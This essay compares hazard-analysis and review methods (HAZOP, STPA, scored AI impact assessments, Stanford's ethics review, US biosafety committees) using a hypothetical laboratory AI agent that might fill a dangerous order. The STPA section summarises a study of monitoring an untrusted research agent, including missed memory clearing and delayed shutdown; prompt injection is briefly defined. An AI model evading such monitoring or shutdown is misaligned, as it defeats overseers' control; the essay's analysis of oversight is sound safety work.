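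IEC also warned in 2001 that a HAZOP team considers only the parts that appear in the design documents. If the laboratory's documents show the agent, the stockroom and the instruments, nobody will ask about an update that the vendor makes to the underlying language model, or about what customers do with their results. Problems in the documented parts can also have causes outside them. IEC noted, too, that teams frequently fail to trace a deviation's effects from one part to the next.

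For screening, HAZOP's worst gap is that it misses harm from a system that works as its designers intended. Suppose a customer orders something dangerous in clear language. The agent reads the order correctly, chooses the right procedures, buys the right amounts, runs the instruments on time and sends the customer what they paid for. No guide word applies because no step deviates from the design.

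Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, include intentional malicious actions among the causes of deviations in HAZOP, so a team should find a saboteur who closes a valve. IEC also wants designers to identify all reasonably foreseeable misuse before the examination starts. But the dangerous customer doesn't tamper with the process, so whether the team notices this customer depends on the wording of the design intent. The dangerous order satisfies the intent of the first step if that intent is "read the order and work out what it asks for". If the intent is instead "accept orders for legitimate work from identified customers", applying "other than" to the customer or the work raises the problem at once. However, whoever wrote the second version had already thought about dangerous customers, so the guide word only reminds the team of what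 a colleague knew.

### Complaints from people who run the studies

Practitioners complain most about how people carry out the method. Crawley recalls that many people who chaired studies in the 1980s had only a few days' experience of them. They rattled off combinations of guide words and parameters without getting a discussion going, and tried every combination even when the result was meaningless. Teams became so used to this that they objected when a chair left something out for a good reason. Mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and Crawley advises stopping when it does, even in the middle of a part.

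Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the leader mainly responsible for a study's quality, but notes that the organisation can also compromise it. The usual response is therefore to train leaders. Crawley says a good leader notices a raised eyebrow and draws that person into the discussion, but does not supply the answer, even after seeing the problem before, because that discourages the team. The rules on team membership also help, because a designer and a user know different things. An organisation that buys an AI agent may find these rules hard to follow. It can easily bring in a technician who works beside the agent, but the people who trained the underlying model work for another company and are unlikely to attend.

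Another reply is to prepare with a list of known hazards. Crawley wants both the leader and the team to read accident databases before they meet, and the IEC suggested in 2001 that teams begin by reviewing known hazards. This helps the team avoid missing something that has already happened elsewhere, but it may also narrow what people think of afterwards, as closed questions can in a survey. To avoid this, a team could finish with the guide words before it opens the database.

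Some criticisms concern the method itself, so better team leaders would not resolve them. Mocellin and colleagues write that HAZOP's formal structure gives practitioners a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. A 2015 critique by the safety specialist Paul Baybutt makes a similar point. Primatech, a consultancy that sells HAZOP training and software, lists a dozen weaknesses from Baybutt's critique in *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*. One is that teams get little guidance on finding the causes of a deviation. Another is that starting from the deviation is counterintuitive, because teams must reason back to its cause and forward to the harm. The IEC had already said in 2001 that no technique can guarantee finding every hazard and that nobody should rely on HAZOP alone for a complex system.

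### STPA: starting from commands

The main alternative to HAZOP is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, derived from her work on accidents. As Pasman and Rogers summarise her argument, accidents can result from faulty interactions between components that each work correctly, so engineers who study components separately will miss these interactions. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which each level, from the shop floor up to the board and the government, directs the level below and receives information back.

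Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains the four stages:

1. List the *losses* that the people involved want to avoid, then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which covers who or what gives commands, to whom, and what feedback comes back. Controllers can be people, teams or programs.
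3. Take each command and ask how it could become an *unsafe control action*. It could be missing, it could cause a hazard when somebody gives it, it could come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it could last too long or stop too soon.
4. Work out *loss scenarios*, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. A bug could cause it, but so could a controller's false belief about the state of the system.

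The four ways for a command to be unsafe are also a fixed list, and they overlap considerably with guide words such as "no", "early" and "late". The main difference is that STPA can find a hazard even when nothing deviates from the design. An analyst might ask when it would be hazardous for the laboratory's agent to give the command "start the run". "When the customer has ordered something dangerous" is a valid answer, even though the agent is doing its job. The same analysis covers the managers, who can command the agent to stop. The analyst asks what happens if they do so too late, or never find out that they should.

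### HAZOP and STPA on machine learning

Engineers have adapted HAZOP to robots and machine learning by changing what counts as a part. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), the parts are operational functions, and the team also examines the flows of data and control between them. Experts have to decide which attributes of each part to question. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) combines HAZOP with UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, to give analysts more guidance. The paper also points out that no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field, and that results become questionable when the boundary of a study is vague. Both problems are worse for a general-purpose AI agent than for a robot arm, because the agent's tasks and boundary can change with every order.

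STPA has recently drawn more interest for AI. Mylius cites *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which applied it to case studies of narrow AI systems. Mylius then tries it on a frontier system, meaning one built on the most capable models. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, and oversees it with monitoring software and human reviewers. Mylius lists six losses, traces one of them through one of 18 hazards, and works out four unsafe control actions in detail.

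Some of the results are ordinary software faults. For example, a bug might stop a command from clearing the agent's memory, and nothing in the system would check whether the memory had been cleared. Others concern the company. Staff might notice a security incident but delay shutting the agent down because a research project is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. Reviewers who examined only the model would probably not think of that delay.

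Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but the demonstration offers only modest support for this. It used a hypothetical company, and nobody ran a HAZOP or a plain brainstorm on the same scenario for comparison. Mylius does compare the results with an earlier safety argument for the scenario, but that argument was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same things, and recommends that companies run a pilot study before adopting STPA.

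The evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of an online service. According to Mylius, they found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result seems worth the effort, although the engineers may have known about the incidents when they started. The analysis also took far more work than any screen allows. Mylius responds to the objection that STPA is too laborious by saying that analysts can consider only the worst losses and reuse much of one analysis in the next.

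Mylius also expects language models to take over some of the work, since STPA breaks it into small tasks with a written record that people can check. Attempts to automate HAZOP go back to the 1980s, with mixed results. Pasman and Rogers report that only 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios from one program, built around 2000, were correct and useful, while another program, from 2005, cut the time by about half. Those programs relied on hand-written rules or stored cases, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do. If models could answer hundreds of routine questions well, the number of combinations of parts, properties and guide words would matter much less, and even small organisations could carry out a full study.

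Even if the analysis were cheaper, STPA would still depend on somebody first writing down the losses. All six in Mylius's demonstration are losses of the AI company's own intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance or ability to operate. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security. The laboratory's managers could easily write a list like the company's. An analyst who worked from it would look for ways the agent might ruin samples, waste money or break the law. The analyst would consider the dangerous customer only as a threat to the laboratory's reputation or legal position, and would not consider the customer at all if nobody could trace the harm back to the laboratory.

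## Questionnaires and scores: AI impact assessments

An AI impact assessment is a form on which an organisation records how a planned system could affect people. The form already lists the losses that matter, usually including harm to outsiders, whereas an STPA analyst has to start by listing them. To complete the form, the contract laboratory's managers would have to consider their customers' privacy and their neighbours' health.

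Some forms turn answers to closed questions into a score that determines which safeguards apply. Others consist of a few yes/no questions, and any yes is a reason to look more closely. A third design uses a written account, which a panel may read and send back with comments.

### Canada: points and levels

Federal institutions in Canada must fill in a scored questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision, such as who gets a visa or a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (measures that reduce the risk), worth up to 77. A department takes 15 per cent off its risk points if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 or more). Its score is then its risk points as a percentage of 169.

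The score puts the system at one of four levels, and the level determines what the department must do. The Government of Canada's (2025) guide to peer review sets the minimum number of experts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

| Score | Level | Impact | Experts for peer review | Person must make final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
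| 0–25% | I | Little to none | None | No |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate | At least one | No |
| 51–75% | III | High | At least one | Yes |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high | At least two | Yes |

According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, the Treasury Board sets each question's points by judging its importance relative to the others. The laboratory isn't a federal institution, but anyone may reuse the tool. The last column below gives made-up but plausible points for the laboratory's agent, assuming the managers expect any accident to be brief, reversible and nearly harmless to health.

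| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Laboratory's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 6 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 75 |

The agent scores 75 ÷ 169, or 44 per cent, which is Level II.

Now suppose the managers realise that a badly chosen procedure could release a gas that kills people in the building. They change three answers, so that the effect on health goes from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and the effects are now irreversible and last for ever. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which the department completed on an older version of the tool, shows that the mildest answer to each of these questions earned one point. If the four options run from one point to four, the changes add nine points.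 The new score is 84 out of 169, just under 50 per cent, and the agent stays at Level II.

If the managers also document enough precautions to earn the deduction, the score falls to 42 per cent. The agent that could kill people then scores lower than the nearly harmless one did without documented precautions. On the same older form, a system received four points for exchanging data with other IT systems, more than the three-point difference between the mildest and gravest effects on health.

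When a form adds up many answers, one very bad answer can't move the total far. This weakness doesn't depend on the made-up points. A system that got the worst possible answer to every question about impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 ÷ 169, or 31 per cent, which is officially "moderate impact". In practice a system that dangerous would pick up points in other areas, but it would need about 34 more to reach Level III.

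The older wording made this worse for grave but unlikely harms. Respondents had to say what the effects on health "will likely be", so they could truthfully answer "little to no impact" about a rare catastrophe. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) changes the question to what effects the decision "could have". This is an improvement, although the answer still counts for only a few points.

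The Treasury Board also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Many questions about a novel system don't have known answers yet, so its score will tend to be too low.

### What one department wrote

Employment and Social Development Canada used its form to assess a model that sorts a backlog of employment insurance claims. New information about a claim can require the department to recalculate the benefit, which happens about 300,000 times a year. The model predicts whether the benefit would go up, go down or stay the same, so the department can close claims where it expects no change.

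The system scored 30 points, 18 of them from questions about data, and was rated Level I. The respondent chose "little to no impact" for all five kinds of harm on the form.

The explanations are poor. The respondent pasted the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog, into six answers, including three that were supposed to explain why the effects would be brief, why they would hardly touch anyone's rights, and why they would hardly touch equality or privacy. The respondent used another paragraph, about letting officers focus on more important claims, to explain the small effects on both health and the environment. Only closed answers earn points, so the pasting did not affect the department's score.

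Under economic effects, the respondent did identify a worst case, in which the model wrongly predicts no change for somebody who is owed a higher benefit. That person could lose money, but the rating was still "little to no impact". The respondent also reported that the system exchanges data with other IT systems, but later earned a mitigation point by answering that it has no connection to any other system.

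The respondent worked in the branch that had the backlog, and a low score spared that branch a peer review, though none of this shows bad faith. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) found similar problems in a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. Respondents had to say whether the stakes were very high but had no room to elaborate, and the mitigation questions covered only whether a documented process existed.

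Canada's main safeguards against weak answers are publication and peer review. Publication lets outsiders notice a pasted paragraph or a contradiction, but they can spot a missing assessment only if they also know which systems exist. Canada published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 entries and found that the entries included little information about the human judgement involved in running the systems.

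A more basic problem with peer review is that it starts at Level II. If careless answers make a system's score too low and put it at Level I, no expert has to check the answers.

Even when an AI system is reviewed, the review may not cover its effects. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone. The department put it at Level II and rated its effect on rights as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long explanation. Experts from the National Research Council focused their review on the modelling. They praised the documentation and suggested trying more complex models, but the department declined because those models would be harder to explain.

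Das and colleagues compared these documents with posts by applicants on Reddit. Applicants wrote about the wait itself, because they were planning around job offers or wanted their parents there for the birth of a child. The researchers argue that the assessment doesn't capture this kind of harm. The department could have found it by asking applicants an open question, although people who post on Reddit aren't a representative sample and their posts can't show that the sorting system caused any particular delay.

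### Australia: one yes is enough

The seven Australian screening questions avoid the averaging problem because a single yes counts no matter how many other answers are no. The questions haven't changed since the first version, the National AI Centre's *AI screening tool* (October 2025).

All seven questions are closed in form, but they need different amounts of thought. Question 1 asks whether the system handles "personal, sensitive, or confidential information", which a reviewer can answer by looking at what goes into the system. Question 5 asks whether it can "operate in a regulated area or can have legal effects on individuals", and the reviewer may need a lawyer to answer it. Question 6 asks whether harm from a wrong decision would be "difficult to contest, reverse, or provide redress for". This question is partly open in practice, because the reviewer has to imagine some wrong decisions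 before answering.

Anyone who thought of the poisonous gas would answer yes to Question 6 for the laboratory's agent. But the question covers only *wrong* decisions, so it would miss a case where the agent correctly fills a customer's order for something dangerous. HAZOP has the same gap. None of the seven questions mentions physical injury. The National AI Centre suggests that healthcare organisations add wording about health, and a laboratory would be wise to do the same. The Centre also refers readers to Annex III of the EU AI Act for more examples, but that list has no entry for laboratory work.

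The agent gets flagged anyway, as the restaurant chatbot does, but whoever receives the form sees only ticked boxes. The form won't mention the dangerous customer unless somebody adds a note.

The Centre asks people to "answer honestly", but the person filling in the form will often be the one who wants the project. The project carries on as usual if all seven answers are no, but any yes means consulting senior leadership or a governance committee before detailed planning. One remedy is to have somebody else answer. *Impact Matters!* (2026) sets out an audit method in which auditors interview the project's staff, study its documents and then rate it on 32 criteria, from green to red. That is far too slow for a screen, but an organisation could have an outsider recheck a random sample of the forms on which every answer was no.

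Canada could borrow the Australian rule and keep its score. For example, any answer of "very high impact" on health could put a system at Level III or above, whatever its total. This would catch the laboratory's agent once its managers had thought of the gas. It would also give respondents a strong reason to choose "high" instead of "very high", so an independent reviewer would have to check that answer.

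### Written accounts and a panel

A written account can include harms that the form doesn't list. The main international guide to writing one is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually known by its number, 42005. The contents list from Standards Australia (2025) has eight headings for benefits and harms: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and environmental impact. It has separate headings for system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

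The headings are a fixed list, but organisations decide what to write under them. Under the misuse heading, the laboratory's managers would have to discuss customers who order something dangerous, which a HAZOP or the Australian questions might not require. But they could write just two vague sentences about taking misuse seriously. The standard is guidance, and a manager who wants the project approved has little reason to write more unless someone will read it critically.

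Stanford University supplies that reader, and gives researchers a reason to satisfy it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the university's Ethics and Society Review, which a Stanford AI institute made a condition of its research grants. The process works like this:

1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It describes the main risks to society, the principles they will follow to reduce them, and how the project's design puts those principles into practice.
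2. The institute reviews the proposals on scientific merit and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, history and philosophy reads the statements. It can raise new risks, ask for changes or suggest collaborators.
4. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute releases the money once the process is complete. The institute keeps the final decision.

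Some of the prompts are close to HAZOP's questions: what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions in use, whose interests the project represents, and whose it leaves out. Stanford HAI (2024), which funds the projects, reports that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals by late 2024. Bias came up in 80 per cent of them, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. AI projects may share these risks, but researchers may also have learned which ones a panel expects to see.

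In one case, the process helped researchers see that their tool could do harm even when it worked as intended. They had proposed a program to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. After reading the example risks in the prompt, they realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel later developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

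The researchers got the idea from a list of examples, so the open prompt wasn't solely responsible. In the first year's interviews, researchers also asked for more structure. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) supports that request. In its first set of workshops, teams brainstormed the effects of an AI companion chatbot. Some worked freely, while others used a structured method, such as drawing a wheel of consequences or thinking through one person's experience. The structured methods had a clear advantage, so the second set of workshops left out free brainstorming.

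A form's structure can also narrow what people write. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students assess an imaginary video chatbot, each using one of three forms, from Canada, Microsoft or a council of US government technology officials. Afterwards, the only students who named stereotyping as a top concern were five who had used Microsoft's form, which mentioned it. Several who had used the US form worried about harm to children, which that form had mentioned.

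The forms widened the students' thinking overall. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent, and some raised problems, such as lost jobs, that nobody in the class had listed beforehand. But every student used a form, so the study can't show whether 80 minutes of discussion without one would have widened their thinking as much.

Several students who used the Canadian form found the scores confusing. One, trying to understand the scoring, wanted to see which other answers would have produced a lower score. A department could use the same information to choose answers that produce the level it wants. It can already do this by trial and error, because the web page displays the score.

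### Whether projects change

In its first year, Stanford's panel handled 41 proposals. It went back and forth at least once with the researchers on all of the large grants and 29 per cent of the small ones. The Stanford Ethics and Society Review reports that 58 per cent of the researchers who responded to a survey after that year felt that the review had influenced their project's design (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 77 per cent), and that all of them were willing to go through it again (87 to 100 per cent). The wide intervals suggest that about 26 people responded, of whom 15 reported an influence.

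These numbers are encouraging, but they come from people describing their own work to a body that controls access to their funding. An "influence" could also be anything from a new collaborator to a reworded paragraph.

Researchers who looked at the work itself found much less change in a different setting. Reviewers at ICLR, a major AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, traced 446 flagged papers that had been through rejection or withdrawal and then appeared elsewhere:

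| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some of those concessions were gone from the next version. A written account can be boilerplate too, since an author can add a paragraph about harm without changing what the project does.

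The 58 and 17 per cent aren't directly comparable, because one measures what researchers felt and the other what they visibly changed. The conference study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned after a flag, so it may understate the effect. Still, timing and leverage probably explain part of the gap. Stanford's panel comments before the work begins, and researchers get their money only when the process is over. Conference reviewers comment when the experiments are mostly finished, and lose their influence once they reject the paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier review, and want authors to disclose previous flags when they resubmit a paper.

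Neither study compared reviewed projects with similar ones that had no review. Some of the changes would have happened anyway, and nobody measured whether the projects did less harm.

### Starting from the use of a general-purpose model

Most assessment forms are designed for a system with one purpose. In the classroom study, half the teams assessed a chatbot for job interviews and half assessed one that users could adapt to anything. Students assessing the adaptable chatbot found that parts of every form didn't fit, especially Canada's, where they had to state what decision the system would make.

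Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, propose organising the questions around the use. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that many organisations adapt to their own needs. A model that sometimes makes things up is a serious risk if it summarises legal contracts, but hardly a risk if it suggests story ideas. The researchers therefore put risks from the model, its training data and its instructions in one group, and risks from the particular problem and setting in another. An organisation can assess a model once and reuse the result, but it has to assess each new use.

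The designers build the questionnaire from a list of known risks. Experts write down the conditions under which each risk might matter, and the designers turn these into closed questions. Open questions about the problem, the users and the people affected give reviewers the context to decide which of the flagged risks are real. Whoever proposes the use describes it first. Once the organisation has chosen a model, a data scientist answers questions about it, and somebody later checks that its licence permits the use.

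In the worked example, a visitor centre plans a chatbot to answer tourists' questions. Tourists can type what they like and see the replies, and some tourists might be malicious, so the questionnaire flags *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody writes input that makes the model misbehave. The questionnaire would flag the same risk for the laboratory's agent, for the same reasons.

Piorkowski and colleagues also treat missing information more cautiously than Canada does. If a model's documentation doesn't mention whether anyone screened the training data for toxic content, they would flag the risk because there is no evidence against it. They let the organisation set the final rule, since it might otherwise have to investigate every model with incomplete documentation.

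The proposal is still a design that the researchers haven't tested on real projects. Five experts wrote 14 conditions for just five risks. At that rate, 100 risks would need about 280 conditions, and some published lists contain thousands of risks. The closed questions can flag only risks on the list, and the researchers left out effects on jobs, communities and the environment because these don't belong to any one part of the system. Someone might mention such a harm in answer to an open question, but the questionnaire wouldn't flag it.

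The method also works only if someone can describe the use in advance. This is possible for the visitor centre, but the laboratory's agent does whatever its customers order, so the description "fills laboratory orders" could cover testing tap water or making a poison. Before the managers could answer the questions properly, they would have to decide which kinds of order the agent may accept, and from whom.

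## Committee judgement that starts from a list: institutional biosafety committees

Biologists who alter genes often have to tell a committee what they plan to do before they start. In the United States, this committee is an *institutional biosafety committee* (IBC), a local panel that reviews work with biological hazards. Its members look up the organism on a list that ranks disease agents by danger, then use the details of the experiment to decide how strict the precautions must be.

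The rules are the *NIH Guidelines*, issued by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. If an institution receives NIH money for research with engineered genetic material, the rules cover all such research there, whoever funds it. NIH concedes in the current version that the guidelines "will never be complete or final", because nobody can foresee every experiment.

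### Who sits on the committee and what it decides

An IBC needs at least five members who together can judge the safety of the research. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no tie to the institution besides committee membership, as Tulane University's rules state. An institution that works at the two highest levels of containment must also appoint a biological safety officer, a specialist who inspects laboratories and advises researchers. Some committees are much larger, such as Virginia Tech's, which recorded 19 voting members at the start of one meeting, though its quorum is five.

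For experiments that need approval in advance, the researcher in charge submits a signed document with five pieces of information:

1. where the DNA comes from
2. what the inserted sequences are
3. which organism will receive them, and what will carry them in
4. whether the researcher wants the organism to make a foreign protein, and which one
5. what containment the laboratory will use

The committee can approve the work at a stated level of containment, attach conditions, send the document back or stop discussing it. In March 2026 the IBC at Main Line Health (2026), a hospital group, decided not to review several incomplete protocols again until the investigator had made every revision it requested. Institutions have a strong reason to respect such decisions, because NIH can suspend funding for a project that breaks the rules, and for other genetic research at the same institution.

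### From category to containment

The kind of experiment determines who must approve it:

| Kind of experiment | Approval |
|---|---|
| Giving microbes a drug resistance that could make disease harder to control | NIH's director and the IBC, after public comment |
| Copying genes for the most potent toxins | NIH's science policy office and the IBC |
| Putting engineered genetic material into human volunteers | The IBC, and any other regulators concerned |
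| Most work with disease agents or their DNA, and much work with animals | The IBC, before the work starts |
| Anything not covered elsewhere | The IBC reviews it, but work can start as soon as the researcher files the document |
| Exempt work, such as some with DNA that stays in its own species | None |

To choose containment, the researcher first looks up the agent's *risk group* in Appendix B of the Guidelines. Agents in Risk Group 1 don't cause disease in healthy adults. Those in Risk Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Groups 3 and 4 both cover serious or lethal disease, but treatments or vaccines may exist for group 3 and usually don't for group 4. The four *biosafety levels* classify laboratories rather than organisms, and each is a set of working practices, equipment and building features. The level often has the same number as the agent's risk group,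 but when NIH revised the list in 1995, its advisers agreed that the risk group was only initial guidance for choosing the level.

Suppose a researcher wants to move one gene from a Risk Group 2 bacterium into a harmless laboratory bacterium. The gene makes an enzyme for digesting sugar and has nothing to do with disease. Many experiments like this are exempt, but suppose this one isn't. The committee would reason roughly as follows:

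1. *Category.* The DNA comes from a disease agent, so the IBC must approve the work in advance.
2. *Listed level.* For DNA from Risk Group 2 in a harmless host, the Guidelines give Biosafety Level 2.
3. *Agent.* The host is harmless, the gene doesn't make it less so, and the rest of the source bacterium is absent.
4. *Procedure.* The researcher will use small volumes and no animals or needles, and won't do anything that throws droplets into the air.
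5. *Decision.* The committee approves the work at Level 1.

In this category the IBC can lower the containment level itself, whereas for most other experiments NIH has to agree. Assessment can also raise the level. Researchers can grow dengue viruses, which are in Risk Group 2, at Level 2, but NIH recommends more containment for inoculating animals with them.

The EU AI Act allows judgement mainly in one direction. A provider can argue that a system matching Annex III is harmless enough for an exemption, but nobody can move an unlisted use into the high-risk class because it looks dangerous. Biosafety committees, by contrast, can't assume that an agent missing from risk groups 2 to 4 belongs in group 1, the lowest-risk group. Somebody has to assess it from its known properties and its relationship to listed agents (NIH, 2013).

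NIH is more lenient about unlisted kinds of experiment. They fall into a category for anything not covered elsewhere, which allows the lowest containment level and lets work begin before the committee has read the registration document. A new technique applied to harmless organisms could therefore begin before anyone but the researcher has thought about it.

All this depends on judgement, and NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process." The list makes that judgement easier to check, because a committee that departs from Level 2 has to explain why.

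### The 2026 draft policy

NIH intends to replace the Guidelines. It published a draft Biosafety Policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August and took comments until 19 October. A timeline in its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) puts the final version in autumn 2026. The policy would take effect six months after the final version is published, so the Guidelines will apply until at least spring 2027.

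The draft, and a table of changes from NIH (2026), show these main differences:

| | Guidelines | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Engineered genetic material | Also natural disease agents, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that spread), but no longer plants |
| Low-risk work | The full committee reviews it | One member or a small group can approve it |
| Lower containment | NIH must agree, with a few exceptions | NIH decides first requests for Risk Groups 3 and 4, and the IBC decides most others |
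| New agents with no classification | Somebody must assess them | NIH must set the level before the IBC can approve |
| Incident reports | Public on request | Posted on the institution's website |

The draft would add requirements for some researchers, although NIH describes the change for low-risk work as removing red tape. A laboratory that studies natural Risk Group 2 bacteria without altering them is outside the current Guidelines but would need approval under the draft. Researchers who make genetically modified mice that need only the lowest containment can currently often start once they file their document. Under the draft, they would have to wait for a delegate's approval if the work poses a potential risk to health, though committees would spend less time on each such case.

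Under the new rule, work with an unclassified agent goes up to NIH, whereas the AI Act lets unlisted uses through. The draft's definition of a novel organism includes those designed with the help of AI. For organisms assembled from several sources, reviewers would have to consider what each sequence does and whether the combination could be worse than its parts. They would have to start by assuming that every sequence works as it did in its original host. Under Canada's scoring tool, by contrast, departments are supposed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know.

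Sending unfamiliar work to a higher authority delays it. NIH promises to handle requests for lower containment "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline.

The risk groups would move from an appendix of the policy to supporting material, which would presumably make the list easier to update. NIH also asked commenters whether reviewers should keep using risk groups as the baseline or start from the biosafety levels recommended in the government's laboratory safety handbook.

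Biosafety professionals had mostly responded before the draft came out. ABSA International (2026), their main association, wrote in March that NIH should keep the risk groups, because people around the world understand them, and should review work in tiers according to risk. Individual members disagreed about how much the list should count. One wanted risk groups to be "one input and not the backbone" of an assessment. Another wanted an online tool to set a mandatory minimum level from an agent's properties, so that scientists and managers could no longer negotiate over safety.

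In *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, a September commentary on the draft, Lingenfelter (2026) argues that biology changes faster than categories do, and asks whether comparable risks get comparable oversight wherever they occur. Under the draft they don't, because it still covers only institutions with NIH funding. It would not cover the contract laboratory with the AI agent if all the laboratory's money came from customers. If the laboratory did receive NIH money, an IBC or its delegate would have to approve each experiment within the policy's scope before it began, and an agent that started such work from an unread order would break the rules. But the committee would mainly be looking for the risk of accidents, and a separate federal policy deals with research whose results somebody could misuse.

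### Complaints about local committees

Much of the criticism comes from people who work with IBCs. ABSA International attached comments from its member surveys. These comments are individual opinions, not measurements, but several describe the same problems.

One is expertise, since a committee of five can't know every field. One member feared administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals. Committees can call in outside experts, as Main Line Health's members proposed doing for the protocols they had sent back.

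Workload is another concern. When it launched the reform in September 2025, NIH invited institutions to reconsider whether their IBCs get as much support as the committees that oversee research on people and animals. Direct evidence that overwork affects decisions is thin. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a Canadian study that interviewed 28 members of animal ethics committees at four universities and concluded that heavy workloads may influence reviews. The study also found a bias towards scientific or institutional interests. The sample was small and did not cover IBCs, but IBCs are built in much the same way. Their workload may also grow. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the volume and speed of biological work, and that some of the laboratories new to this work will have no biosafety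 staff.

Members also review their colleagues' work. They may not take part in decisions on their own projects, except to provide information, and minutes in Kent State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* record one member leaving while the others discussed that member's protocol. No such rule stops members from judging the project of a colleague who might review their own work next month. Unaffiliated community members help, but the insiders can easily outvote them. Two of the nine people at that Kent State meeting were unaffiliated.

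Outsiders have had little chance to check the results. Since June 2025 institutions have had to post the minutes of IBC meetings online, and under NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026) they should summarise the research and document the committee's review. Outsiders can therefore read a committee's reasons, but the draft policy does not make NIH responsible for routinely rechecking them. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter control of pathogen research, told NIH (2026) in January that the agency could play a greater part in approving individual projects. It also wanted the new policy to become law and apply universally.

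More auditing could have side effects. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, a 2026 white paper, argues that whether a decision can be defended already shapes it as much as the actual risk does. Main Line Health's members worried that the protocols would fail an external audit, but they also said that the missing detail prevented a meaningful risk assessment. In this case, both concerns led to the same demand.

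### The case for local judgement

Participants in a December 2025 meeting summarised by NIH (2026) took the opposite view from Biosafety Now and discussed letting IBCs decide more cases on site without consulting NIH. The best argument for this is that safety depends partly on things that no national list can contain but a local committee can find out, such as that a ventilation system keeps failing or that the only trained technician has just left. The draft lets the IBC demand more precautions because of what it knows about the building and the staff, even where NIH has approved the experiment.

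A committee can also ask the researcher about an unclear plan, and the researcher can often remove a hazard by changing a step. A list can only be used to check whether the original plan matches an entry. At Main Line Health, the dialogue with researchers broke down because members were unhappy with the tone of the replies and with repeated reviews that made no progress, so dialogue works only if the committee can refuse to continue.

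Committees also differ in their judgements. One ABSA member complained of "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" across institutions, even for agents in the same risk group, and nine people endorsed the comment. A shared starting point reduces these differences only if committees have to justify departing from it.

### What an AI committee would need

An organisation could set up a similar committee for AI quickly, but giving it an agreed classification to start from would be harder. Stanford's review panel for research grants has experts and influence over funding, but its members begin each case with the researchers' own account of the risks rather than a risk level that someone else assigned.

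A simple classification could depend on what a system can do before a person checks it. Here is an invented example:

| Starting level | What the system does unchecked | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since a person reads every output before using it | Ordinary software checks |
| 2 | Deals with outsiders, but mistakes are easy to reverse | Records, and a way to reach a person |
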